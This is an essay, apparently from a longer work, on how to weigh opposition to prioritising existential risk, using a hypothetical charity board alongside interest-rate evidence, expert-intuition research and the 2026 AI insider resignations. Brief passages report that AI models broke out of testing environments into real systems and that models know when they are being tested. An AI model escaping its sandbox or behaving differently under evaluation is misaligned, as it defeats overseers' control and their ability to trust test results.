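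A commenter in the 2011 LessWrong exchange went further and defended the habit of not acting on abstract beliefs at all. The commenter argued that outside technical fields like physics, beliefs about distant and abstract matters are generally worse than chance, even when very clever people hold them. On this view, such beliefs do little harm because most people keep them separate from the practical beliefs that guide their actions, but intellectuals get into trouble by trying to make the two consistent. The commenter thought the results ranged from wasted money, as in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and considered it better to do a modest amount of good in a field where people soon discover their mistakes.

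Another reader called the claim that abstract beliefs are worse than chance an overstatement, and the commenter agreed. If it were true, you could beat chance by believing the opposite of whatever you concluded. But a weaker version makes sense, because feedback lets people correct their mistakes, as Ruth can when mosquito nets fail to reach a village. Some work on existential risk also gets feedback. For example, the designers of a test that detects new pathogens in sewage can find out this winter whether it works.

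The habit also makes inaction look safer than it is. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2001 with a toll bridge. A cautious revenue forecaster assumes that half as many cars will cross as expected, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many. An AI researcher who refuses to predict anything dramatic is being cautious like the forecaster. If she then builds the system as though nothing dramatic will happen, she makes the same mistake as an engineer who designs the bridge for half the expected traffic.

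The philosopher Nick Beckstead offered a more moderate rule in *Common sense as a prior* (2013), a LessWrong post. He recommended starting from what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and tried to be accurate. You choose these people by signs of good judgement that most of us would accept, such as a record of success in their fields, so you can't pick only those who already agree with you. If you explain your reasoning to them and they aren't persuaded, you should become less confident. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid also thought that people should base their starting beliefs on common sense (Econlib, 2005).

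Under Beckstead's rule, a sensible person's doubt carries some weight even if she argues badly. But Beckstead argued in his doctoral thesis that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important, so the rule doesn't automatically favour the opposition. It is also hard to apply when most sensible people have never considered the question. In 2013 few had thought about extinction from AI, and one could only guess what they would say if they did. Today the common view seems to be that the danger is real but other problems come first, which partly supports each side.

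### Multiplying guesses

Distrust of long arguments is easiest to defend when the argument ends in a number. Suppose that a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and an analyst gives each of them a probability of 0.5. The chance of all five is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%.

If the analyst had given each step a probability of 0.8, the result would have been 33%. Few people could explain why a step like "the company fails to notice the problem" should get 0.8 rather than 0.5, but the choice changes the result tenfold.

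The participants in the 2011 exchange disagreed about the implications. multifoliaterose had raised the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things more likely to happen together than one of them alone. In a well-known experiment, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario was a special case of the first group's. multifoliaterose reasoned that if people overestimate the likelihood of detailed stories like this, calculations about existential risk could come out far too high.

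A critic replied that these calculations correct the fallacy, because people commit it when they don't multiply probabilities, and the calculations multiply them explicitly. The critic also doubted that the experiment showed a general weakness for detailed stories. An invasion of Poland would be a reason to break off relations, and the first group might not have thought of it. The critic predicted that the effect would have disappeared if the extra event had been a flood in California.

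multifoliaterose answered that a single step can hide several. "The company fails to notice the problem" might really mean that its tests miss the problem and that no employee reports it. If each of five steps at 0.8 is really two steps at 0.8, the answer falls from 33% to 11%. Another participant added that a biased analyst could push every number slightly in the same direction, and the multiplication would turn five small nudges into a large one. The critic was willing to grant this about particular calculations, but wanted to see which step was wrong. multifoliaterose said that was difficult, because nobody can prove most of these probabilities false.

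I would be wrong to treat this as a draw.

The critic was right about the fallacy, since multiplying the probabilities corrects it, and multifoliaterose was right that a neat calculation can hide bad inputs. But bad inputs can also make the result too low. If a disaster requires five steps, and the first has a probability of 0.5 and each later one rises to 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of disaster is about 20%. An analyst who judged each step in isolation at 0.5 would have reported 3%. Another participant noted that there may also be several routes to the same disaster. Five independent routes with a 3% chance each give a combined chance of about 14%.

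Distrust of the calculation is a reason for uncertainty about the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. Someone who finds 3% and 33% equally plausible should put the risk at about 18%. To justify an estimate near zero, an opponent needs a reason to think the true figure is lower than the calculation suggests, such as a poor record for predictions of this kind.

### Learning from disagreement

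Ruth's opposition could be informative even if she never explains it. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people can't disagree about a probability if they have the same prior, update it correctly on their evidence, and have common knowledge of their current estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

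People who meet Aumann's conditions can reach agreement without sharing their evidence. Suppose Ruth gives the grant a 20% chance of achieving anything, and the trustee who proposed it says 70%. If they both meet the conditions, he can infer from her figure that she has probably seen something discouraging, so he lowers his. She can then infer from his new figure how strong his evidence must be, and she adjusts hers. They can continue until they agree. Implicit knowledge would be no obstacle for people like this, because their estimates would reflect it even if they couldn't put it into words.

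Real trustees don't behave like this. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue that the usual cause is self-deception. Each side thinks it reasons better than the other, and they can't both be right. Cowen and Hanson call such disagreements dishonest, by which they mean that people break standards of reasoning they would endorse. If this is right, the proposer shouldn't dismiss Ruth's 20% just because his own argument feels stronger to him, since hers feels stronger to her.

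One reply is to deny that people should share a prior. Ruth may have started out more sceptical of grand projects, and she and the proposer could then disagree for ever without either making a mistake. Hanson has argued against this too. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* explains that he thinks people should treat how they came to have their priors as further evidence. If Ruth is sceptical only because she grew up in a sceptical family, she has no more reason to trust her starting point than the proposer's. The post calls the common prior a major crux for arguments that people should defer to others, meaning a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view, but it leaves open whether Hanson's argument is right.

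We can learn from disagreement without settling any of this. Disagreement among sensible people is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable someone's reasoning is. How much it should count depends heavily on whether those people reached their views independently.

Suppose that a supporter is 90% sure that existential risk deserves priority, and ten friends disagree. Each friend would disagree with probability 0.6 if the supporter were wrong and 0.4 if the supporter were right, a ratio of 1.5. If all ten thought it through independently, the ratios multiply:

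1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58.

The supporter's odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 9 to 58, or from 90% to 13%. But if the ten friends are repeating what they read in two newspaper columns, and each columnist's opinion has the same ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is only 2.25. The supporter should then move only to 80%, because the ten opinions come from just two sources.

The acquaintances of 2011 were probably somewhere in between. People who know the same person have often gone to similar universities and read similar things. *Ingroup deference*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a worse problem, which it calls a deference cycle. If Ann trusts Bob's opinion, Bob trusts Carol's and Carol trusts Ann's, all three can grow more confident without any of them having looked at the question.

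It would therefore have helped if multifoliaterose had asked each acquaintance how they reached their view. Someone with implicit knowledge couldn't have explained what was wrong with the cause, but could still have said whether their doubt came from years of running projects or from a conversation at a party.

### When to trust a hunch

Psychologists have some idea of when hunches are worth trusting. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied experts with excellent intuition, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to identify where they disagreed and found that they agreed on most points.

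Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people develop reliable intuition when their environment is regular enough to contain cues that predict what will happen, and when they have had plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback. A nurse on a ward for premature babies meets both conditions. She may sense that a baby has an infection before any test shows it, because she has seen hundreds of babies and soon found out which ones were ill. People who pick stocks or predict distant political events generally don't meet these conditions. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable, because people can feel very sure about things they had no opportunity to learn.

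The same person can have good intuition about one part of a job and bad intuition about another. Ruth has seen about three hundred research teams promise results, and she usually learned within a few years which ones delivered. If she senses that this team will miss its deadlines, the board should take her seriously. But she has had no practice estimating how likely a pandemic is to end civilisation, or how much a given vaccine platform would reduce that chance. She may be uneasy because she doubts the team, but mistake that feeling for a judgement about the risk or the vaccine platform.

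Extinction provides no feedback of the kind Kahneman and Klein describe, because nobody has watched a hundred civilisations and seen which ones survived. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If humanity had faced a 20% risk of extinction in each of the past ten centuries, it would have had only an 11% chance of surviving them all, but anyone alive to check would still have found a perfect record. Geological evidence can set some limits on estimates of the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids, but not from technologies that are only a few years old.

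People do get feedback on some smaller events, such as laboratory accidents and false alarms from early-warning systems, and a virologist or a missile officer may learn from them what the approach of something worse would look like. This makes their hunches about accidents more reliable than a philosopher's. But they still have to guess how often an accident would lead to a catastrophe that ends civilisation, and nothing in their experience corrects that guess.

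The manioc growers could develop a safe way to prepare the root without understanding why it worked, because families who prepared it badly fell ill. No similar process could have taught people how seriously to take extinction. If opponents do have knowledge they cannot put into words, it is much more likely to be about charities, experts and arguments than about the size of the risk.

### Looking for the answer in interest rates

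Hayek thought that when tin becomes scarce, the higher price leads manufacturers to use less of it, even if they don't know why it is scarce. Prices might also reveal what millions of investors believe about the future, including beliefs that none of them could explain. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at long-term real interest rates (interest rates after inflation).

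They argue that people who expect to be rich or dead in twenty years have less reason to save today. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest, so real interest rates should be high if investors expect AI to either transform the economy or destroy humanity. Rates were low, so either advanced AI was further off than many in the field believed, or markets were badly mistaken.

A textbook version of the argument is

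r = ρ + δ + γg.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which grew out of the post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish define transformative AI that goes well as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. If γ is 1, expecting such growth would add around 30 percentage points to interest rates. The paper also reports that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher long-term real rates.

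Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that the American 30-year real interest rate was 2.75%, the highest in at least two decades but within the normal range. He took this as evidence that markets did not expect explosive growth soon, though he thought it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether markets expected 5% growth.

The method works much less well for the probabilities of extinction that people argue about. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, which by the formula would raise the interest rate by only 0.35 points. Rates often move by more than that. According to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), the 30-year yield before adjusting for inflation was 0.66 points higher in late November than at its low in February. A 50% chance of extinction over the same period would add 2.3 points, which would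 be much easier to notice. Interest rates are therefore some evidence that investors don't expect doom, but they give someone who thinks a 10% risk is an emergency no reason to change their mind.

Real rates have risen since the interview. *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the 10-year figure for 2 December. Economists disagree about the reason. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because investors expect more growth. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) blames the government's budget deficit instead. Neither explanation involves investors who have stopped saving because they expect to die.

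In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined American government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. If the releases had made investors expect either faster growth or extinction, yields should have risen. Instead, yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

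In a simple model, this means that the average release lowered investors' expectations of yearly growth by about 0.05 points, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited plenty, by about 0.1 points. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an earlier version of the study, points out that bond prices can't distinguish the two outcomes, because money would be useless in either. Bond prices are therefore a poor guide to what investors think about existential risk in particular.

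The result has also attracted several other explanations:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while leaving others worse off and keen to hold safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. An earlier model, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), predicted that rates would rise.
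- Faster growth would bring in more tax and make government debt safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth a year would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion, which would push yields down.
- Something else may have moved interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, also found that rates fell around AI releases, although their estimates of the long-run real rate rose by about a point after 2020. They call the overall rise a puzzle.

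People might not save less even if they expected extinction. One reader of the original post argued that someone who fears extinction should still plan to survive, since savings matter only in that case. Another pointed out that people who expect a disaster short of extinction may save more, which would lower interest rates. Investors also have little to gain from being right about the end of the world, so they may not have thought hard about it.

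Bond prices therefore don't show that opponents have a well-founded sense that the danger is small. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) looks at spending instead. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and expected to spend about twice that in 2026, which makes sense only if they expect profits to grow enormously. People with money at stake evidently disagree about AI too, and nobody has yet found a price that reflects only their views on extinction.

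### How Karnofsky put his doubts into words

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a long LessWrong post explaining why he wouldn't recommend donating to the institute. Many people had found the institute's ideas about dangerous AI unconvincing without saying exactly why. Karnofsky turned that reaction into a list of claims that other people could check, which made it much more useful than a vague doubt.

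Some of Karnofsky's claims were about the danger itself. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts in the world to achieve a goal, and a tool, which gives people information and lets them decide. Google Maps, his example of a tool, works out the best route but doesn't drive you there. He argued that if developers could build very powerful tools, they might never need to build dangerous agents. He also thought the institute's story required many more things to be true than its supporters realised, which is the same worry about long chains of argument. Other claims were about the organisation, which he thought had few impressive achievements and too little contact with people who might have corrected it.

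The replies addressed these points separately, which would have been impossible if Karnofsky had offered only a hunch. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, accepted several of the criticisms of it. Yudkowsky disputed the point about tools, partly because people might follow a powerful system's advice without understanding its consequences. Developers have since built agents anyway, because customers want work done as well as advice. Karnofsky had some reason to be sceptical of the institute, more than he had to be reassured about AI.

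In 2016 he published *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, which explained that he now considered the risks of advanced AI much more important than he once had. By then he was leading the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder that had made those risks a priority. His change of mind doesn't prove that his first view was wrong, because he had also grown close to people in the field. When the funder made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that he lived with two AI safety researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them. But he had written down his reasons in 2012, so anyone who suspects that his friends persuaded him can check which of those reasons still hold.

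Ruth could try something similar before the board votes. This proposal reminds her of others that failed, and she could write down what those had in common. If none of those teams had its own laboratory and this one doesn't either, the board has an objection it can investigate. If they had little in common except that they competed with malaria work for money, her resistance may come from that competition rather than from a flaw in this proposal.

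## Do the same explanations apply to supporters?

Paul, the trustee who proposed the pandemic grant, has motives too. If the board agrees, he may enjoy being the man who got a malaria charity to help save civilisation. Perhaps his friends admire people who work on existential risk, or he hopes for a job at an institute that studies pandemics. Ruth can suspect him of these motives as easily as he can suspect her of guarding her budget.

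### Standing among supporters

Saving the world is an attractive cause to be seen supporting, because it promises to benefit everyone and decades may pass before anyone can tell whether it has worked. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a humorous 2016 talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, argues that this kind of appeal helps draw people to the cause. He complained of "comic-book ethics", in which a few clever heroes rescue the universe, and of rich men in technology who think they are Batman. He also said that the wish for status could push enthusiasts towards extreme views, because more outlandish ideas earn them more credibility by showing that they dare to follow an argument wherever it leads.

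This could work as a signal. A banker who tells a dinner party that AI will probably kill everyone may lose some respect, but someone whose friends all work on AI safety loses none and shows that they belong to the group. Status could also lead supporters to exaggerate the probability. If listeners routinely halve an enthusiast's estimates, a speaker who wants them to believe 10% has to say 20%, and once listeners notice this, they will start dividing by four.

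The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The reply addresses the worry that AI risk looks like millenarianism, the recurring belief that the world is about to change completely, and also examines in detail whether the core idea is right. That examination matters more, because Cegłowski's portrait of the enthusiasts could be accurate even if they were right about AI. One of his objections is also weaker now. He compared AI risk to string theory because nobody could test it with the technology of the time. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems.

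Concern about extinction earns people status only in some circles. In an online discussion some years ago, one participant thought that existential risk had a "coolness factor" among LessWrong readers that global poverty lacked. Another replied that this was a tiny group and that the much larger and richer world around it hardly cared. Both could be right, since most people want the approval of the hundred or so people they know. But the earliest supporters had few people to impress, so signalling explains why people joined an established community better than it explains why others started it. It also explains Paul poorly if his only audience is a board of sceptical doctors.

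### Salaries and a sense of importance

In the simple model of motivated reasoning, discomfort pulls a person's belief below what the evidence supports. A reward for believing would pull it the other way. Suppose that believing in a probability *q* brings a benefit of *B* times *q*, perhaps because a researcher's salary and sense of purpose depend on the danger being real. With *p* as the probability that the evidence supports and *k* as the cost of error, the same reasoning as before gives

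q = p + B/(2k).

If *p* is 0.20, *B* is 1 and *k* is 5, the researcher's belief is 0.30. The motive doesn't have to be money. Yoshua Bengio found it hard to think of his life's work as dangerous, and a scientist who has spent ten years warning the public would presumably also find it hard to accept that there was nothing to warn about.

Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), by Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, extends the charge to the people who pay for the research. They ask readers to imagine a billionaire whose technology does some harm now and might wipe out humanity later. He could distract governments from regulating the present harm by funding thinkers who concentrate on the distant danger. They call it "no coincidence" that institutes studying the existential risks of AI get much of their money from billionaires who are also developing AI. They say they consider the philosophers'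 intentions good.

The billionaire's plan would work on the public only if talk of extinction made people less worried about present harms, and it did not in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Such talk can also invite the regulation that the plan is meant to avoid. In September 2026, Fortune reported, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the industry's own warnings when he promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But funding can distort a field even if nobody plans it. If donors are interested mainly in extinction, researchers who share that interest find jobs, while those who would have studied biased hiring software do something else.

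### Are the warnings marketing?

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) traces bold claims about AI back to the field's early days and blames them on vague theory and the temptation to exploit the turmoil around the technology. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour turns this into a charge against today's companies. He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that both feeds hype and depends on it. A machine that could kill everyone sounds worth a great deal of investment. The danger also gives a company a reason to keep building, because if careful people stop, careless ones will build it first.

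Seymour grants that the insiders believe what they say. That makes his version harder to answer than the usual accusation of a stunt, because proving they are sincere doesn't rebut it.

He also argues that the danger is a fantasy. He says a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does, so it could never acquire a new one, such as avoiding being switched off. But a system can do damage without having goals in any deeper sense. When the models broke into computers last summer, the owners had the same problem whether the models wanted to get in or only behaved as if they did. This is far from showing that later models will kill everyone, but it means the thermostat comparison can't rule that out.

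Another version of the charge is that companies want regulation that suits them. If mandatory safety tests cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would have to close. A large company could therefore ask for strict rules out of self-interest. If this explained their positions, the big companies and their leaders would be on the same side, but they are not. As the election spending showed, Anthropic backs stronger safeguards, while OpenAI's president has spent a lot of money helping to fund the campaign against strict state laws, even though the charge implies that such laws would protect OpenAI from competition.

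Comparing companies is also a rough test of the charge that they talk about extinction to sell AI. If such talk helped sales, we would expect every AI company to do it, but Meta, which knows advertising well, has said very little about extinction. Yet Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that senior researchers at Meta were among more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The Meta researchers' worry can hardly have come from their employer's marketing.

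But the comparison involves only a few companies, which sell themselves in different ways. Anthropic presents itself as the responsible one, so warnings might help its business even if they would hurt Meta's. A better test is whether a company gives anything up because of the danger it describes. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. After the summer's break-outs, both Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause training while they investigated, but Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

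Investors don't seem to mind the warnings either. In September Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Seymour would expect this, but so would someone who thinks investors like the product and ignore the warnings.

### The resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

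Several people who still worked in the industry said similar things. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) notes that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had publicly asked whether things were moving too fast hours before Coxon's post.

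Coxon insisted that the fears were "not a marketing stunt", and there is good evidence that his own were not. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Someone who exaggerated AI's power in order to raise the share price would have waited. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticized that company at least as harshly, accusing its staff of not having taken in what was at stake.

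Giving up the shares shows that he wanted something else more, possibly fame. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the thread had 169 million views within five days. But only the attention he expected beforehand could have motivated him. The obvious precedent, Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, drew about six million views. That much attention would still tempt some people, and giving up money makes a resignation a better story.

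His later comments to Mills are harder to explain as a bid for fame, because alleging a scandal would have drawn more attention. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he was worried about what competition would make it do later.

The colleagues who stayed took less of a risk, because their chief executive was saying similar things. Dario Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed and, as paddo points out, published a plan to keep building. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence is a stronger sign of candour than his 10% figure, because the remark is awkward for a company that markets itself on safety and is about to sell its shares.

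*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the following days. A slowdown would reduce their sales, which suggests they meant it. But it could also preserve their lead over smaller rivals, depending on whom it applied to, so the call is weak evidence of their motives until someone specifies the terms.

### What insiders can see

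Supporters inside AI companies may have private information, because they use models that outsiders haven't seen. Coxon told Mills that models knowing they are being tested had become "just a daily fact" of his work. He also told the BBC that the people still at Anthropic were frightened, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, perhaps the people who know most are the most worried. But people who quit OpenAI founded Anthropic as a more safety-minded company, and its early recruits probably shared that outlook. Those recruits would now be senior, and they would be worried even if they had learned nothing new since joining.

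Some of the worry must come from arguments that anyone can read. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction, or something similarly severe, from losing control of AI. Those researchers had not seen the models of 2026. Hubinger's 10% covers only the next ten years, so he is more worried than they were, but the difference isn't large enough to imply that he has seen something terrible.

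Outsiders can still learn from him and his colleagues. Kahneman and Klein argue that intuition can be trusted where there are regular patterns and quick feedback. Both conditions hold fairly well for someone who trains models and finds out within weeks what they can do. If such a person says the next model is far better at hacking, outsiders should generally believe it, and they can check once the company releases the model. But that experience doesn't teach him or his colleagues how likely such a model is to kill everyone, just as Ruth's experience hasn't taught her about pandemics.

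### Who joins the field

People who work on existential risk mostly agree that it is important, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 200 students take a course on the dangers of AI, and the arguments would convince 60 of them if they were good and 20 if they were bad. Only students who are convinced go on to work in the field, so a survey of the field will find that everyone agrees in either case. The share of the original 200 who were convinced, 30% or 10%, would be more useful for judging the arguments, but the survey can't measure it because it leaves out the students who weren't convinced.

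In a survey from February 2026, for example, people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who allowed the organisers to publish their estimates, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nobody answered below 5%, whereas some members of the public give extinction from AI no chance. The organisers warned that the group was self-selected. One critic complained that they had also chosen guests partly for sharing a particular outlook, and had given them memos to read. An organiser replied that many of the guests had thought about these questions long before.

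The answers are still informative, because selection can't easily explain how much these people disagreed. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. A group that rewarded members for being as alarmed as possible would probably have given answers clustered more tightly near the top. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, so the median of 25% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

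The respondents also said where they thought more resources should go, which bears on the charge of self-interest. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI seizing power by itself, the field's best-known cause. Only 15% put technical AI safety research among the areas most in need of significantly more resources, and it ranked tenth out of fourteen. We would expect people protecting their budgets to answer differently. However, advocacy and policy ranked higher, and some respondents presumably do that work for a living.

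When people enter a field because they already hold a belief, their agreement is weaker evidence for it, but they may still be right. People who think tumours are harmless don't become oncologists, yet oncologists are right that tumours can be dangerous. However, oncologists can support their view with evidence from patients, and people who study extinction have no equivalent.

### Who writes the criticism

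Selection affects the critics as well. Someone who concludes that AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to spend years on the subject, write books about it and prepare answers to every objection, while someone who concludes that it won't has a reason to think about something else. Similarly, most doctors who consider homeopathy useless have never read a homeopathic textbook and would probably lose a debate on its finer points to a well-prepared homeopath.

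The critics who do write are therefore unusual. Many are angry about the movement's politics, dislike its leaders, or enjoy making fun of it. Suppose that 1,000 people read the case for prioritising existential risk and reject it, 900 calmly and 100 angrily. If 1% of the calm ones and 20% of the angry ones each publish an article, there will be 9 calm articles and 20 angry ones. More than two-thirds of the published criticism will come from the angry tenth of the critics. Paul could read all 29 articles, find most of them unfair, and conclude that nobody has a good objection. That would be the same mistake as surveying the 59 leaders and concluding that everybody who has studied the subject is worried.

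Money can change who writes about a risk. Climate change is real, but there have been many polished arguments against it, partly because fossil fuel companies had profits to defend. AI companies had no such reason to fund scepticism about extinction while the warnings weren't costing them money, and even the industry's recent campaign advertisements have mostly avoided the subject. If the companies do start paying sceptics, sceptical articles will become more polite and better researched, but readers will have a new reason to question them.

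Some critics are careful too. David Thorstad, in his work on the value of reducing risk, and Holden Karnofsky, in his 2012 assessment of the Singularity Institute, both took the arguments seriously enough to find particular faults. Readers can judge the strength of the case against better from its best examples than from the average, which mostly reflects what sort of person bothers to write.

### When do the motives cancel out?

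When both sides have motives, people can safely ignore them only if they are about equally strong. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of catastrophe. With the numbers used above, Ruth's discomfort lowers her estimate to 10% and Paul's sense of importance raises his to 30%, so a colleague who averaged the two would get the right answer. If Paul's motive were a fifth as strong, his estimate would be 22% and the average would be 16%, so a colleague who ignored the motives would end up with an estimate that was too low.

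The strength of these motives varies from person to person. An engineer with a million dollars in AI shares has more money at stake than most safety researchers, but a safety researcher's job, friendships and reputation may all depend on his belief in the risk. Most of the public has none of these interests. None of the experiments on motivated reasoning described earlier measured both sides of this dispute, so nobody can assume that the biases are equal or that the other side's is worse.

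Equal motives remove one reason for preferring Ruth's opinion to Paul's, or his to hers, but they don't make either of them more reliable. The board may be able to judge better by asking what each stands to gain or lose. If the grant would cut Ruth's programme by a third and give Paul only a good story to tell, someone should check her figures first. If he has applied for a job at the institute that would receive the money, someone should check his as well.

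## What observations would tell the explanations apart?

Knowing what Ruth and Paul stand to gain doesn't show whether those interests changed what they believe. Suppose the institute hoping for the grant sends the board a new report that puts the risk of a civilisation-ending pandemic well above earlier estimates. Ruth reads it and doesn't change her mind. Paul thinks she is protecting her budget, while Ruth says the institute always publishes alarming figures when it needs money. Her reaction fits both explanations equally well.

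### Bias or distrust?

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, describe the same difficulty with climate change. A person who rejects evidence of global warming may be defending an existing belief, or may want the right answer but not find the source credible. They argue that motivated reasoning is hard to identify, not that it is rare.

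Experiments don't automatically solve the problem. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common designs. In one, researchers describe the same method as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile source. Both designs also change how well the information fits what people already thought and how much reason they have to trust it, so a difference in responses doesn't by itself show that politics biased them. For example, someone who sees a thermometer reading 35°C on a snowy day will suspect the thermometer without engaging in motivated reasoning.

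*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows mathematically that, in one natural model of belief, every person with a motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent". This is someone with no motive who started from different beliefs but would hold the same beliefs as the first person after they both saw the same evidence, whatever it was.

For example, suppose the evidence Anna starts with supports even odds that a danger is real, but her motive halves whatever odds the evidence supports, so she believes 1 to 2. Ben has no motive and also starts at 1 to 2. They both read a report that is four times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't. Anna's evidence now supports 4 to 1, which she halves to 2 to 1, and Ben also reaches 2 to 1. A second report of the same strength takes them both to 8 to 1. An observer who sees only their beliefs cannot tell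 which of them has the motive, however many reports they read.

This is awkward for Ruth's defenders as well as for Paul, because showing that a reasonable person could have reacted to the report as she did is not evidence that she has no motive.

Explanations based on motives are also easy to reverse. In an online discussion of why two groups of forecasters disagreed about existential risk, one participant objected to the suggestion that people who work on the risk gain from exaggerating it, pointing out that AI developers gain money and status by playing it down. The same argument could also be made about nuclear war or climate change instead of AI. The participant accepted that motivated reasoning might explain some of the disagreement but wanted further evidence, which seems right. Anyone who proposes a motive should say in advance what they would expect to see if it were absent.

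### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can tell the explanations apart by changing something other than the evidence, such as who is listening or the penalty for a wrong answer. The table lists what we would expect to see if each explanation were the only reason for a person's opposition.

| What changes | Stated reasons | Signalling | Motivated reasoning | Implicit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
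| Answers become private | No change | Opposition falls if the audience disliked the cause | No change | No change |
| Researchers pay for accuracy | No change | Answers move towards private beliefs | Little change, unless people hear of the payment before they weigh the evidence | No change |
| The remedy changes but the risk does not | Same probability, perhaps a different vote | Stated probability shifts if the audience cares about the remedy | Probability falls when the remedy is unwelcome | Same probability, perhaps a different vote |
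| New information arrives | Opposition falls if the information answers the objection | Little change until the audience changes its mind | Welcome news counts for more than unwelcome news | Arguments do little, but the results of similar projects do more |
| Expertise rises | Mistaken objections disappear | Opposition follows the views of expert colleagues | People find better arguments for the same conclusion | Opposition is strongest among people with relevant practice |
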